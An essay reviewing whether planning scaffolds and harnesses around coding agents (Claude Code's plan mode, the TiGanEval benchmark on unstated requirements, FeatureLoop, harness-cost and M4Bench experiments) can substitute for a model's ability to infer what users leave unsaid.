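# Planning scaffolds as substitutes for abilities a language model lacks

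## What planning scaffolds do and what a model may lack

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and reports back to the person who set the task. Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent investigates and writes a plan before changing anything. The usual argument for planning first is that an agent that starts coding immediately may solve the wrong problem.

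People often leave requirements out when they describe a task, either because they do not think of them or because they do not know them. An agent that follows the description exactly can then deliver work that matches it but is still broken. Researchers and developers disagree about the remedy. Some think the model itself has to get better at working out what the user left unsaid. Others expect better software around the model to make up the difference. A third view is that planning steps are temporary supports, worth having until models no longer need them.

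### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To open a file or run a test, it needs other software, called a harness, that acts on its output. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own coding agent, defines the harness as the layer around the model that provides the tools and manages the text the model sees. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka also includes prompts, stored state and control flow. Permissions and the rules for when to stop are also part of the harness.

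*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the machine and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again.

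A model works only from its prompt and what it learned in training. A log file on disk affects the work only after a tool call brings its contents into the prompt, and the model chooses which tool calls to make. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window. As a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary, which can omit details.

This loop allows a model to investigate, ask questions and plan on its own. Bolin points out that the message that ends a turn may well be a follow-up question to the user. A planning scaffold is the part of a harness that makes the model write, keep or follow an explicit plan, whether or not it would have done so on its own.

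### A retry module that charges twice

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the benchmark TiGanEval, gives a small example of the difficulty. A shop's online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". This is sensible, but according to the request logs, a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost. A module that simply pays again will charge many of those customers twice. The shop needs exactly one charge per order, and an agent that reads the payment records can find that the order has already been charged and complete it without paying again.

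The stated requirement is what the instruction asks for, which here is the retry module. The true requirements are everything the finished work must satisfy, whether or not the user mentioned it or knows about it, and here they include charging the customer only once. The difference between the two is the specification gap. The user does not know that timed-out payments go through, so writing the instruction more carefully would not have closed the gap.

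### A plan mode, step by step

Claude Code's plan mode is a useful example because both Anthropic and an outside programmer have described it. A user enters it by pressing Shift+Tab or starting a request with /plan. The model can also enter it unasked with the EnterPlanMode tool, which Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists as needing no permission from the user.

When plan mode starts, the harness adds text to the prompt. Ronacher (2025) examined the implementation and quoted much of this text in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*. It begins with an order to edit nothing except the plan file, then lays out four phases. The model is to understand the request by reading code and asking questions, design an approach, review the design, and write down the one approach it recommends. The written plan should be short enough to scan and include the paths of the critical files. Reminders that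 the session is read-only recur throughout. Ronacher had expected more, and thought a user could probably get similar behaviour by pasting in a similar prompt.

In the review phase, the model has to check that its plans "align with the user's original request". In the payment case, the faulty plan to add a module that pays again does align with that request, so a model that makes only this check will approve it. The phase also has the broader goal of alignment with the user's intentions, so a model could interpret the instruction more broadly and reject the plan.

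During planning, the model can read files and explore with shell commands, so it can access the payment logs. According to Anthropic, where Claude Code's auto mode is available, a second model by default reviews each command and either allows or blocks it. Without auto mode, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. The model asks the user questions through a separate tool, AskUserQuestion, which shows multiple-choice options and also accepts a typed answer. A question stays open until the user answers it, unless the user has set a time limit, after which the model proceeds on its own judgment.

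Ronacher describes the plan as a markdown file with no structure beyond its text, stored in a folder that belongs to Claude Code. When the model has finished the file, it calls a tool named ExitPlanMode, and the harness shows the plan to the user in a prompt that never times out. The user can change the plan in an editor, send the model back to plan some more, or approve it.

When the user approves the plan, plan mode ends and editing begins. At that point, the user chooses whether to review each edit by hand or let the work proceed in auto mode. In auto mode, the model is encouraged to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the user is less likely to hear about a doubt that arises only during editing. An optional setting also lets the user clear the planning conversation on approval. If the user does this, the model's prompt no longer includes anything it read in the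 logs but left out of the plan, unless it reads the logs again.

Accounts differ on what keeps the model from editing early. Ronacher, writing on 17 December 2025, had expected the tools to become read-only, but they did not. The model could still use the editing tool, and used it to write the plan, so he attributed the restriction to "just prompt reinforcement". According to Anthropic's documentation as of December 2026, which covers versions up to 2.1.302, edits are blocked until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions altogether.

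Both accounts may be right. A tool can be in the model's list while the harness refuses most calls to it, and Ronacher described himself as a devoted user of the setting that gives the agent every permission, which is close to the case Anthropic exempts. The product has also kept changing. According to an earlier copy of Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, versions 2.1.212 through 2.1.217 handled commands during planning more strictly than the versions before or after them. The safest reading is that by late 2026 permissions enforce the ban in ordinary sessions, while sessions with the bypass available rely mostly on the prompt. Ronacher's post doesn't show how ordinary sessions worked in 2025.

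This matters less for unstated requirements than it might seem. A hard block guarantees that the model has time to look around before it edits, but the model may still not look at the payment logs or understand them.

Liu and colleagues built their own plan mode for TiGanEval, and their harness enforces it by removing the editing and submission tools during planning. The harness also adds a tool called write_plan. Once the model calls it, the harness saves the text to PLAN.md, restores the other tools and switches to a new prompt, under which the model carries out the plan and delivers once. A simulated user answers questions, but nobody approves the plan. Unlike the planning prompt Ronacher quotes, theirs describes the owner's messages as "evidence about the project, not a specification" and warns that the owner may be wrong about causes.

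Other companies offer much the same thing. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a read-only mode in which the agent can explore code and ask clarifying questions but cannot modify files.

Anthropic recommends planning when the user is unsure of the approach, when a change touches several files or when the code is unfamiliar, and suggests skipping the plan if the user could describe the change in one sentence. This is reasonable advice about effort, but it is poorly suited to specification gaps because the user cannot see them. For example, "Add a retry module to pay again" is one sentence, so the user would skip the plan even though the request has such a gap.

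### Other planning scaffolds

Plan modes are only one design. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts planning scaffolds into four kinds. In linear decomposition, the model writes a single sequence of steps and then follows it. Structure-grounded scaffolds derive the steps from a map of the project, such as a graph of which pieces of code depend on which, so that one edit leads to the others it requires. Search-based scaffolds have the model try several plans or partial solutions and use feedback, such as test results, to decide which to pursue. Orchestrated scaffolds divide the work among roles, such as planner, coder and tester, and pass each role's output to the others.

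A plan mode of the sort described above is mostly linear decomposition, and Fu and colleagues discuss files such as PLAN.md under that heading. They see such files as useful because the plan survives when the context window fills up, people can review it, and the agent can reload it in a later session. The weakness they identify is that the agent commits to one decomposition, and if that is incomplete or misaligned, the harness offers little exploration of alternatives. For example, if the plan is to pay again, saving it does not prevent a double charge.

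Search might fix this, but it needs a way to rank the candidates. If the only tests check that a failed payment triggers a retry, the search will favour modules that reliably retry.

### Information, inference and disposition

An agent has delivered the module that charges customers twice. It could have lacked any of several abilities, which call for quite different remedies even though the resulting bug looks the same.

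If the shop keeps no logs, or the only record of completed charges is in a system the agent cannot reach, the agent lacks information. It cannot look up the fact that timed-out payments go through. A good model might still suspect the problem from general knowledge of payment systems, and ask about it or guard against it, but no model could learn the fact from the project itself. To find out, the agent needs access to the payment records or a person who knows.

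In Liu and colleagues' example, the logs are available. If the model opens them, so that its prompt contains both the timeouts and the completed charges, and it still writes a module that pays again, then it lacks inference, because it had the evidence and drew no conclusion from it.

Alternatively, the model may be able to infer the requirement but not try, because it treats the request as the whole job. It never opens the logs, or opens them only to find out which call times out, yet it would give the right answer at once if someone asked whether the timed-out payments had been charged. Such a model lacks the disposition to infer the requirement, meaning that it doesn't do so by default but does when a prompt calls for it. The term need not imply anything about motives.

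One can distinguish a failure of inference from a failure of disposition by showing the model the log and asking the question directly. A wrong answer suggests that the model can't make the inference, while a right one suggests that it can but isn't disposed to. This test overstates the model's ability, because asking whether a timed-out payment was charged already identifies what the model needed to notice. A vaguer prompt, such as an instruction to find out what the task requires before starting, reveals less and is closer to what a plan mode adds.

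It is not always clear which of the three a model lacked when it failed. TiGanEval is designed so that every true requirement can be discovered from the project, so missing information is never the cause, which leaves the other two. When Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs, the agent never made the decisive check in 5 of them. This looks like a lack of disposition, though a model may also skip a check because it doesn't know the check would be decisive. In 21 others, the agent replayed a recorded case and the violation appeared in the output, but the agent made no edit, which could be due to either lack.

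The split also makes it clearer where a plan mode could help. It gives the model a chance to ask questions, which helps if the user has the missing information. It also affects disposition fairly directly, since a model without editing tools that is told to investigate will probably investigate more. Its effect on inference is less obvious, because the model gets more evidence in its prompt and more room to reason before the first edit, but may still not make the connection.

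### What it would mean to substitute for an ability

A planning scaffold substitutes for an ability if it lets a model without that ability perform like a model that has it. In the payment case, the weaker model in plan mode would have to start from the same seven-word request and deliver one charge per order. It would also have to handle many tasks with different gaps, about as dependably as a model that finds such gaps without a scaffold.

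This is a much stronger claim than that the scaffold helps. Write $P(m,h)$ for the share of such tasks on which model $m$ with harness $h$ meets every true requirement. Let $w$ be a model without the ability and $a$ a comparable model with it, and let $s$ and $0$ stand for the harness with and without the planning scaffold. The scaffold helps if

$$P(w,s) > P(w,0),$$

and it substitutes only if

$$P(w,s) \approx P(a,0).$$

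In a hypothetical example, the weaker model succeeds on 10% of the tasks unaided and the stronger one on 70%. A scaffold that raises the weaker model's success rate to 25% more than doubles it but closes only a quarter of the gap between the two models.

In practice there may be no model $a$ to compare with. The same model given a complete instruction is a workable stand-in, since it has nothing left to infer. This sets the bar somewhat high, because a model with the ability would still need effort to work out what the complete instruction states.

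The tasks also have to be ones the scaffold's designer did not have in mind. If the designer added "before repeating any payment, check whether the first one succeeded" to the planning prompt, the weaker model would probably handle the retry module well. But the designer, not the model, would have inferred that the check was needed, and the model might still miss a different kind of gap, such as one involving time zones.

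The person who approves the plan can also supply what the model lacks. A user who reads "on timeout, submit the payment again" may wonder what happens if the first payment went through, and correct the plan so that nobody gets charged twice. This is perhaps the best practical reason to use a plan mode, but the human supplied the missing inference. The model is no better at finding the next gap, and the arrangement works only when the reviewer knows enough and is paying attention. The user in the example wrote the request from a mistaken picture of what a timeout means and could easily approve a plan built on the same picture. Anthropic concedes in its advice on permission prompts that by the tenth approval "you're not really reviewing anymore, you're just clicking through". Reviewers may do better with plans, which are more interesting than shell commands and need approval less often. Still,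 a success in Claude Code's plan mode can come from the model or from the reviewer, whereas in TiGanEval's version nobody reviews the plan before the work begins.

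## The case that the model itself must improve

Liu and colleagues hold that an agent should treat the user's instruction as evidence about the task and work out the remaining requirements from the project. They call this ability outcome alignment. In their view, current models mostly lack it, harness engineering alone will not make up for that, and developers should build it into the next generation of models.

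### What users leave out

Their case begins with how people use coding agents. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Liu and colleagues drew 100 of these at random, with about 17 user messages each on average. In 56 of them, annotators found that the first instruction left out something that later turned out to be necessary. The annotators then went through the later messages in those 56 sessions, excluding ones that added nothing (such as "continue"), and judged that the agent could reasonably have inferred 52% of the new requirements before the user stated them.

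The share of requirements that an agent could infer at the outset is probably smaller than 52%, though it is unclear how much smaller. The paper's abstract describes the 52% as inferable from the project, but the annotators considered everything that came before the user's message, including errors and test results from the agent's own work. A plan mode runs before those errors and results exist. If a crash in the tenth exchange reveals a requirement, an agent reading the code at the start might predict the crash but can't see it. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, and hindsight makes most requirements look more obvious.

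An agent can find some requirements from the start. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Jinja, an open-source Python library whose contribution guide requires tests, documentation and a changelog entry with every code change. The model Qwen 3.5 Flash was asked to make one function case-insensitive. It wrote the code, tests and documentation and passed all 171 functional checks, but it never updated the changelog. The task description did not mention a changelog, so the agent could have learned of the requirement only by reading the guide.

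When an agent misses something like this, the user has to catch it. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work after about half their prompts. That figure includes reports of ordinary bugs as well as missed requirements, and the developers in the sample are early adopters.

Other evidence suggests that agents could foresee much less than half of what users add later. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks in which a user develops one feature of an open-source project over several requests. Earlier requests hinted at 42 of the 147 groups of later requirements. Only 16 groups, or 11%, were clear and safe enough for an agent to build before the user asked, while 85 depended on information that nobody could have had earlier.

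The two studies count different things. Feng and colleagues assumed that everything the user had requested so far already worked, whereas Liu and colleagues treated a visible failure as evidence from which the agent could infer the next requirement. Part of the 52% may therefore be the agent's own unfinished work. FeatureLoop has the opposite bias, because its designers wrote each stage to add new behaviour. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary programming. But even on the more generous count, nearly half of the useful later requirements could not have been inferred by any agent, so a better model would still have needed the user to supply them.

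### The definition

Liu and colleagues define outcome alignment formally. The project fixes a set of true requirements $R = \{r_1, \dots, r_n\}$ before the work begins. Each $r_i$ is a yes/no test on the state of the project: $r_i(x) = 1$ if state $x$ meets the requirement, and $r_i(x) = 0$ if it doesn't. The outcome is the product of the tests,

$$U(x; R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i(x),$$

which equals 1 only if every requirement holds. A checkout that retries reliably and logs every attempt but charges the customer twice has an outcome of 0.

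The user has their own version of the requirements, $\tilde{R}_k$, where $k$ counts the deliveries so far. It may omit parts of $R$ and may include mistaken beliefs about causes. The agent's working estimate, $\hat{R}_t$, starts from the instruction and can change at every step $t$. The estimate can get closer to $R$ in two ways.

One way goes through the user. The agent delivers work that violates a requirement, and the user sees a consequence $\omega_k$, such as a customer charged twice. The user then revises their understanding and writes a new instruction $i_{k+1}$:

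$$(\tilde{R}_k,\ \omega_k)\ \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ }\ (\tilde{R}_{k+1},\ i_{k+1}).$$

Here $\mu$ stands for the user's behaviour, which is partly random. The agent learns of the requirement from the new instruction, after the damage is done.

The other way needs no delivery. At each step the agent chooses an action $a_t$, such as opening a log, and updates its estimate in light of its history $h_t$, meaning everything it has done and seen so far:

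$$(\hat{R}_t,\ h_t)\ \xrightarrow{\ \pi\ }\ (\hat{R}_{t+1},\ a_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's behaviour. In the payment example, this is the agent that finds the completed charges in the records before writing any code.

An agent executes an instruction literally if its estimate never goes beyond what the user has stated, so that $\hat{R}_t = \tilde{R}_k$ throughout the round. It is outcome aligned if it delivers a state $x$ with $U(x; R) = 1$ before the user has stated all the requirements.

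This defines the ability by its results, since nobody can observe $\hat{R}_t$ directly. An agent that always guards payments against duplicates would pass the payment example without opening a log. A single success is so weak as evidence of inference that a test needs many tasks with different gaps.

### How TiGanEval works

TiGanEval has 64 tasks, each with five true requirements. Forty are software tasks adapted from an existing benchmark of long engineering jobs. The other 24 are research tasks, such as designing a machine-learning experiment or a study of how a device performs. AI agents running on Claude Opus 5 drafted the tasks with TiGanTrans, a pipeline that takes a fully specified task and removes the stated rules while leaving the evidence for them. Human experts then checked that each task's evidence determines a single correct behaviour and that no file gives a requirement away.

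The partial instruction includes none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks and one requirement in half of them. It never includes more than two.

Liu and colleagues ran each model under three conditions. Under Full, the agent gets the complete specification and may deliver once. Under Partial, it gets the partial instruction and may deliver up to four times. The system prompts for Full and Partial differ only in the number of deliveries, and both describe the owner's messages as evidence, as the plan-mode prompt does. Under Literal, the agent gets the partial instruction and a prompt that forbids it to go beyond what the owner asked for. After a failed delivery, another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, plays the owner and writes the next message from a description of one visible consequence of the failure, without seeing the list of requirements. Score is the share of requirements that a delivery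 meets, and Success is the share of tasks on which it meets all five.

One of the tasks shows what this involves. A fictional owner named Marek wants a program that compares a company's servers with their declared settings every night. It should produce a queue of discrepancies for the duty operator and one compliance number for the Monday meeting. His message explains that the comparison must ignore the order of the settings and that a missing reading is not a confirmed change. That is one of the five requirements. The other four concern matters he never mentions:

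- A discrepancy that persists for several nights keeps a single row in the records.
- A discrepancy that clears and later returns gets a new row.
- The compliance number counts against the services that the company declared, not those that happened to report.
- Deleting a declaration also removes the records that belong to it.

The agent can find all four in a README file, a module that defines the record format, and four recorded runs it can replay.

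Given the full specification, GPT-5.6-Luna met all five requirements in its only delivery. Given Marek's message instead, it first met only the requirement he had stated, then met three, four and finally five over the next three deliveries as he reported one problem after another. His first complaint was about duplicate rows, and Luna's repair also fixed the handling of discrepancies that return, which he had not mentioned. Kimi-K3 started better, finding two of the unstated requirements in the records before its first delivery. GPT-5.6-Sol met two requirements on its first attempt and never met more. It fixed one symptom of a problem, but after it was told about a second symptom, it twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

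### What the eight frontier models did

The table gives the results in percent. Except in the column for four deliveries, they refer to the first delivery.

| Model | Literal Score | Partial Score | Full Score | Partial Success | Partial Success after four deliveries | Full Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 28.1 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
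| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.9 | 41.6 | 84.1 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7 | 68.8 | 92.2 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3 | 66.3 | 94.4 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 30.6 | 55.3 | 94.4 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

Success falls by 53 to 67 points when the instruction changes from full to partial. Score falls by less, 23 to 43 points, because Success requires meeting all five requirements. If a model meets each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five on $0.92^5 \approx 66\%$ of tasks. At 60% each, it meets all five on only $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$. Success is the right measure for a user who needs the whole job done, but Score better measures how much the models fail to infer, and it shows that they still infer a good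 deal.

Partial beats Literal for every model, by 15.7 to 34.1 Score points at the first delivery and by 7.2 to 24.1 after four. These differences are too large to be noise. When Liu and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation three times for two of the models, the standard deviation was at most 4.3 Score points. Four small open-weight models that they also tested completed at most 16% of the tasks even with the full specification, so we can learn little about inference from their results.

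The gap is wider on research tasks. With the full specification, the eight models completed 89% of the software tasks on average, but only 49% of the research tasks. With the partial instruction, they reached between 56% and 81% of their own Full Score on software, and between 30% and 66% on research. GPT-5.6-Sol completed no research tasks in four attempts. Liu and colleagues think the gap is wider on research because a missed software requirement usually causes a failure when the agent replays a recorded run. A missed research requirement, such as a control condition or a limit on a measurement range, causes no failure, so the agent has to read the records to find it. If this is right, the models find requirements mostly by running into failures.

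Feedback helped, but it left many problems unfixed. After the first delivery, when the simulated user reported a problem, the models fixed it by the next delivery in 37.0% to 58.7% of cases. They met at most 17.6% of the remaining requirements before the user reported them. Across the eight models, 40% of reported problems were still there two deliveries later, although the same models had met 84% of those requirements under Full.

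One reason is that the user describes a symptom, but the agent has to satisfy a general rule. In one task, the user reports that a program sometimes finishes reading a response without releasing the network connection. The program must close the connection exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops halfway, and must never read from it afterwards. An agent that fixes only the reported case has not met this requirement, but its own tests will pass if they cover only that case.

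Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs, drawn from all twelve models under Partial, and assigned each run one main cause. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled evidence. In 25 of these, it made up a rule where the project documents a different one, and kept to it across deliveries. In another 21, the runs already mentioned, it left a visible violation alone. It repaired only the reported case in 11 runs, followed a mistaken belief of the owner that the records contradicted in 10, and never made the decisive check in 5. Of the remaining 28 runs, 24 ended in a breakdown such as an endless loop, and in 4 a repair broke something that had worked.

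In the two largest groups, the agents found the evidence but overrode it. This makes it less likely that agents only need more time to look around, and harder to attribute the fault to ignorance of the project.

### The argument and its weak points

These results support an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Given the complete specification, frontier models usually complete the tasks.
2. The project contains evidence for every requirement that the partial instruction omits, and the agent has the tools to examine it.
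3. Given the partial instruction, the same models with the same tools usually fail.
4. So they fail because they do not infer the missing requirements.
5. So the models themselves have to improve.

Even if inference is missing, the model itself may not have to improve, because software around it might be able to prompt or supply that inference. The only direct evidence against this is an experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which adding a plan mode did not raise Success for any of the three models they tried. They conclude only that better models are necessary, not that harnesses are useless.

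The first premise holds well for the software tasks but less well for research, where models fail about half the time even with the full specification. It looks weaker still outside TiGanEval. Twelve models completed only 40.3% of Feng and colleagues' tasks when given the complete requirements at the outset, and 51.6% when given the same requirements one stage at a time. On tasks like these, a model that inferred every requirement perfectly would still fail more often than not. This limits how much users would gain if models improved only at inference, but it doesn't undermine the comparison within TiGanEval, where each model is compared with itself.

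The staged result also complicates the comparison between Full and Partial. Models did better with stages even though the stages added no requirements to the final target, so how requirements are introduced matters as well as their content. TiGanEval's full instruction has one paragraph per requirement and works as a checklist, and losing that checklist may cause some of the drop from Full to Partial. This effect is probably modest, since models could allow for the partial instruction being incomplete and write their own checklist, but nobody has measured it separately.

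The second premise depends on the human reviewers' judgement that the evidence in each task supports only one reading. That judgement can be difficult, as Marek's task shows. He asks for "a record we can audit", but one of the hidden requirements is that deleting a declaration removes its records. A careful engineer might well have kept them. An agent could discover the requirement from the recorded runs, which show that the project deletes these records, but it could also reasonably miss it. A score for human engineers working from the same partial instructions would show how demanding the tasks are, but Liu and colleagues do not give one.

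The third premise also has a small mismatch. The system prompt includes the number of deliveries allowed, which is four under Partial and one under Full. An agent that knows it has three more attempts may sensibly deliver early to see what the owner thinks, which would lower its first score without any failure of inference. Early delivery can't explain the whole gap, because Success was still 16 to 47 points below Full after four deliveries, with feedback after each failed one.

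A broader objection is that the tasks are synthetic. A model drafted them, an invented owner poses them, and their designers withheld at least three requirements out of five. Real instructions are usually more complete. In 44 of the 100 SWE-chat sessions, the first instruction was complete. The drop of 53 to 67 points therefore measures the loss when instructions omit a lot, and the loss on an average request is surely smaller. The Jinja case suggests that the problem also occurs in ordinary projects, but it is only one case.

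Another objection is that the Literal condition's prompt forbids inference. The agent must treat the owner's requests as "the complete specification" and may not use documentation, records or failed experiments to find further requirements. Nobody deploys an agent with such instructions. Liu and colleagues use the condition as a control, which shows that models infer a substantial part of what is missing when allowed to. But the 15.7 to 34.1 points are not the difference between an ordinary coding agent and an ideal one. Ordinary agents have neither the Literal prompt's ban nor the Partial prompt's explicit advice, and probably perform somewhere between the two conditions.

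The Partial prompt supports the argument in one respect, because it already tells agents that the owner may be wrong about causes and that they should inspect the project. The remaining failures therefore cannot be due to a missing instruction to look further, though agents may still have needed a more forceful or specific prompt.

Finally, OpenAI has released newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month before the TiGanEval paper appeared. The paper's eight frontier models also include none from Anthropic or Google. On FeatureLoop, Feng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra completed 59.0% of tasks from the full specification, against 52.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With staged requests and corrections, the two were nearly level at 72.1% and 70.5%. Most of FeatureLoop's later requirements are impossible to foresee, so these figures don't show whether the newer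 model infers more unstated requirements. If newer models do close the gap on TiGanEval, the reported numbers would be obsolete, but the result would support the view that improvement has to come from the model.

### A parallel from robotics

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, found a similar pattern in robots. They tested three vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. On 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts per instruction, the strongest model, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. They then left out one kind of information at a time from the instructions.

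| What the model had to work out | Example of such an instruction | Success lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Which object or place the speaker means | "Put the banana in the bowl on the left." | 2.8 |
| The action | "The banana should be in the bowl." | 4.5 |
| The separate steps | "Put all the fruit in the bowl." | 7.6 to 10.4 |
| The goal | "I need room on this table." | 15.2 |

Having to work out a goal lowered one model's performance more than five times as much as having to identify an object in view. The other two models lost less overall but showed the same contrast.

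Xu and Wu also had fifty participants watch videos of 15 of the tasks and write down how they would ask another person to do them. For tasks with a single movement, participants used 9.1 words on average and made the whole task explicit. For tasks with three or more movements, where these models most need detail, they used only 15.8 words and stated only about a fifth of the steps separately.

This result from a quite different kind of model supports the view that models handle explicit instructions better than implied ones, but it doesn't demonstrate Liu and colleagues' claim a second time. An instruction that gives only a goal contains far less information than one that merely points at an object, and some of what it omits may be impossible to recover. For example, "I need room on this table" does not determine whether the banana belongs in the bowl or in the bin. Part of the 15.2 points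 is therefore due to missing information, which TiGanEval's reviewers were there to exclude, rather than to failed inference.

The robots also had trouble with tasks that took several steps, for reasons unrelated to inference. One of the models, $\pi_0$-FAST, succeeded 8.2% of the time when it received all the commands at once, and 19.5% of the time when the software around it issued the same commands one by one.

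## The case that a better harness can make up the difference

Users work with a language model inside a harness, and it makes no difference to them which of the two a correct result came from. For example, a model that often gets long multiplications wrong can write a one-line program, have the harness run it and report the exact answer, so the system multiplies reliably even though the model doesn't. Proponents of better harnesses expect that a harness can similarly make up for a model's failure to meet unstated requirements.

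A harness can add information that the model's prompt would otherwise lack, such as a specification or a company's refund rules. It can add computation by running a program or calling the model again for a separate step. It can also add checking by comparing the work with a standard and reporting where it falls short. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* makes a similar distinction between guides, which steer an agent before it acts, and sensors, which give it feedback afterwards. Böckeler also separates computational guides and sensors, such as scripts and static analysis, from inferential ones, such as written principles and review agents. The usefulness of inferential guides and sensors is limited by the ability of the model that reads or runs them.

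The gain from Literal to Partial prompting in TiGanEval already showed that harnesses can matter. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes an addition that a model could hardly make for itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long jobs too early as its context window filled, and summarising the conversation did not fix this. Having the harness clear the window, start a fresh agent and give it a written handoff did work, and Anthropic came to treat these resets as essential for that model. Replacing one general-purpose coding harness with another seems to do less, since *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found no clear average difference on the same model. The most striking gains come from harnesses built for a particular job.

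### A cheap model that passes every test

Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, had Codex build the same web service ten times per condition. The service sits between a shop's customers and its order system. It has to answer product searches, validate the data coming from both sides and, after each successful search, publish the first product it found to a message queue. Every agent received a detailed brief. Agents in the harness condition also received machine-readable interface specifications, examples, and tools for testing their work as they went. Jain then ran 178 hidden acceptance tests on each service and accepted it only if it passed them all.

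GPT-6 Sol passed in all ten runs both with and without the harness. With it, Sol used about 10.5 times as many tokens, took nearly three times as long and cost $2.68 per run instead of $0.41. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, passed in three of ten runs without the harness and in all ten with it, when it cost $0.27 per run. For this service, Luna with the harness therefore cost a third less than Sol without it. Both models are newer than the GPT-5.6 models of the same names in TiGanEval.

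If the harness had no effect on Luna, a split as uneven as three passes versus ten would occur only about 0.3% of the time. Ten runs is still a small sample, so ten passes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The result for Sol also makes Jain a more credible source, because Jain founded the contract-testing company Specmatic and had expected the harness to save tokens.

Luna, the weaker model $w$, scored 10 of 10 with the harness, and Sol, the stronger model $a$, scored 10 of 10 without it, so $P(w,s) = P(a,0)$. Taken at face value, this is substitution. But Jain's specifications described the service the agents were building, so Jain did not test the harness on a task it wasn't written for.

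*Harnesses pay where models vary* (Foma, 2026), a commentary by an AI agent, describes the errors Luna made without the harness. When a request to create a record timed out, the service was supposed to report that the request was still pending and provide a link for checking on it, but some of Luna's versions returned an error. Some messages carried an extra header that broke the agreed format. One version looked for its access key under ORDER_API_API_KEY instead of ORDER_API_KEY. Even the rejected runs passed at least 144 of the 178 tests.

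The specifications given to the other agents included worked examples for these failure cases. The timeout example closely resembles the retry module. A specification that included it would have prevented the checkout failure too, but only because its author already knew something that the user in the checkout case does not.

The brief strictly contained enough information, since Sol passed every test with nothing else. Luna also completed the task three times unaided. Foma quotes Jain as saying that the harness "did not unlock a capability Luna lacked". It made Luna consistent at meeting requirements that someone had already worked out. That is valuable to anyone paying for the tokens, but it is different from discovering the requirements. Jain always supplied the specifications and the testing tools together, so the experiment can't show which helped more. For models like Sol, Jain now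 suggests running the tests once at the end, but this hasn't been tested yet.

### Written procedures and hospital data

Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing information by itself in *M4Bench*. In 28 tasks, they asked coding agents to compute medical variables from two databases of hospital records. One variable is the SOFA score, which measures how badly an intensive-care patient's organs are failing. To compute it, an agent needs more than the published definition. It also has to know how the database encodes each drug, which measurements belong together and what to do when one is missing. The reference code follows the convention of counting a missing organ component as zero, and an agent could study the patient records for a long time without discovering this.

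In half of the main runs, the agent received a written procedure for its task, which two clinicians had reviewed. The procedure contained rules and item codes but no answers or runnable code. The score was the share of values that matched the reference, averaged over the output's columns. With the procedure, the score rose from 0.747 to 0.867 for Claude Code, running Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.703 to 0.839 for Codex, running GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.5.

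In further runs, Codex scored 0.554 with a procedure written for a different task and 0.553 with no procedure, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the gain. On eight tasks, the clinical rules alone, without item codes or advice on the database, added 0.162. The full procedure added only another 0.024, which could easily be noise. These eight tasks lean towards large effects, but it seems fairly safe to say that the agents mostly needed to be told the rules.

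GPT 5.4 Mini gained more from the procedure than GPT 5.5 did, and its score with the procedure was higher than GPT 5.5's without it (0.802 against 0.767). But each model closed a little under half of the gap between its original score and a perfect one, so the smaller model may have gained more only because it started with a lower score.

This pattern does not hold for the small open model gpt-oss-20b, which gained just 0.008 on eight tasks (95% interval −0.072 to 0.088). None of its runs passed every check. Ill and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and think it suggests that written procedures do not replace basic coding ability. That seems right to me only in the modest sense that an agent must be able to apply a rule to benefit from it.

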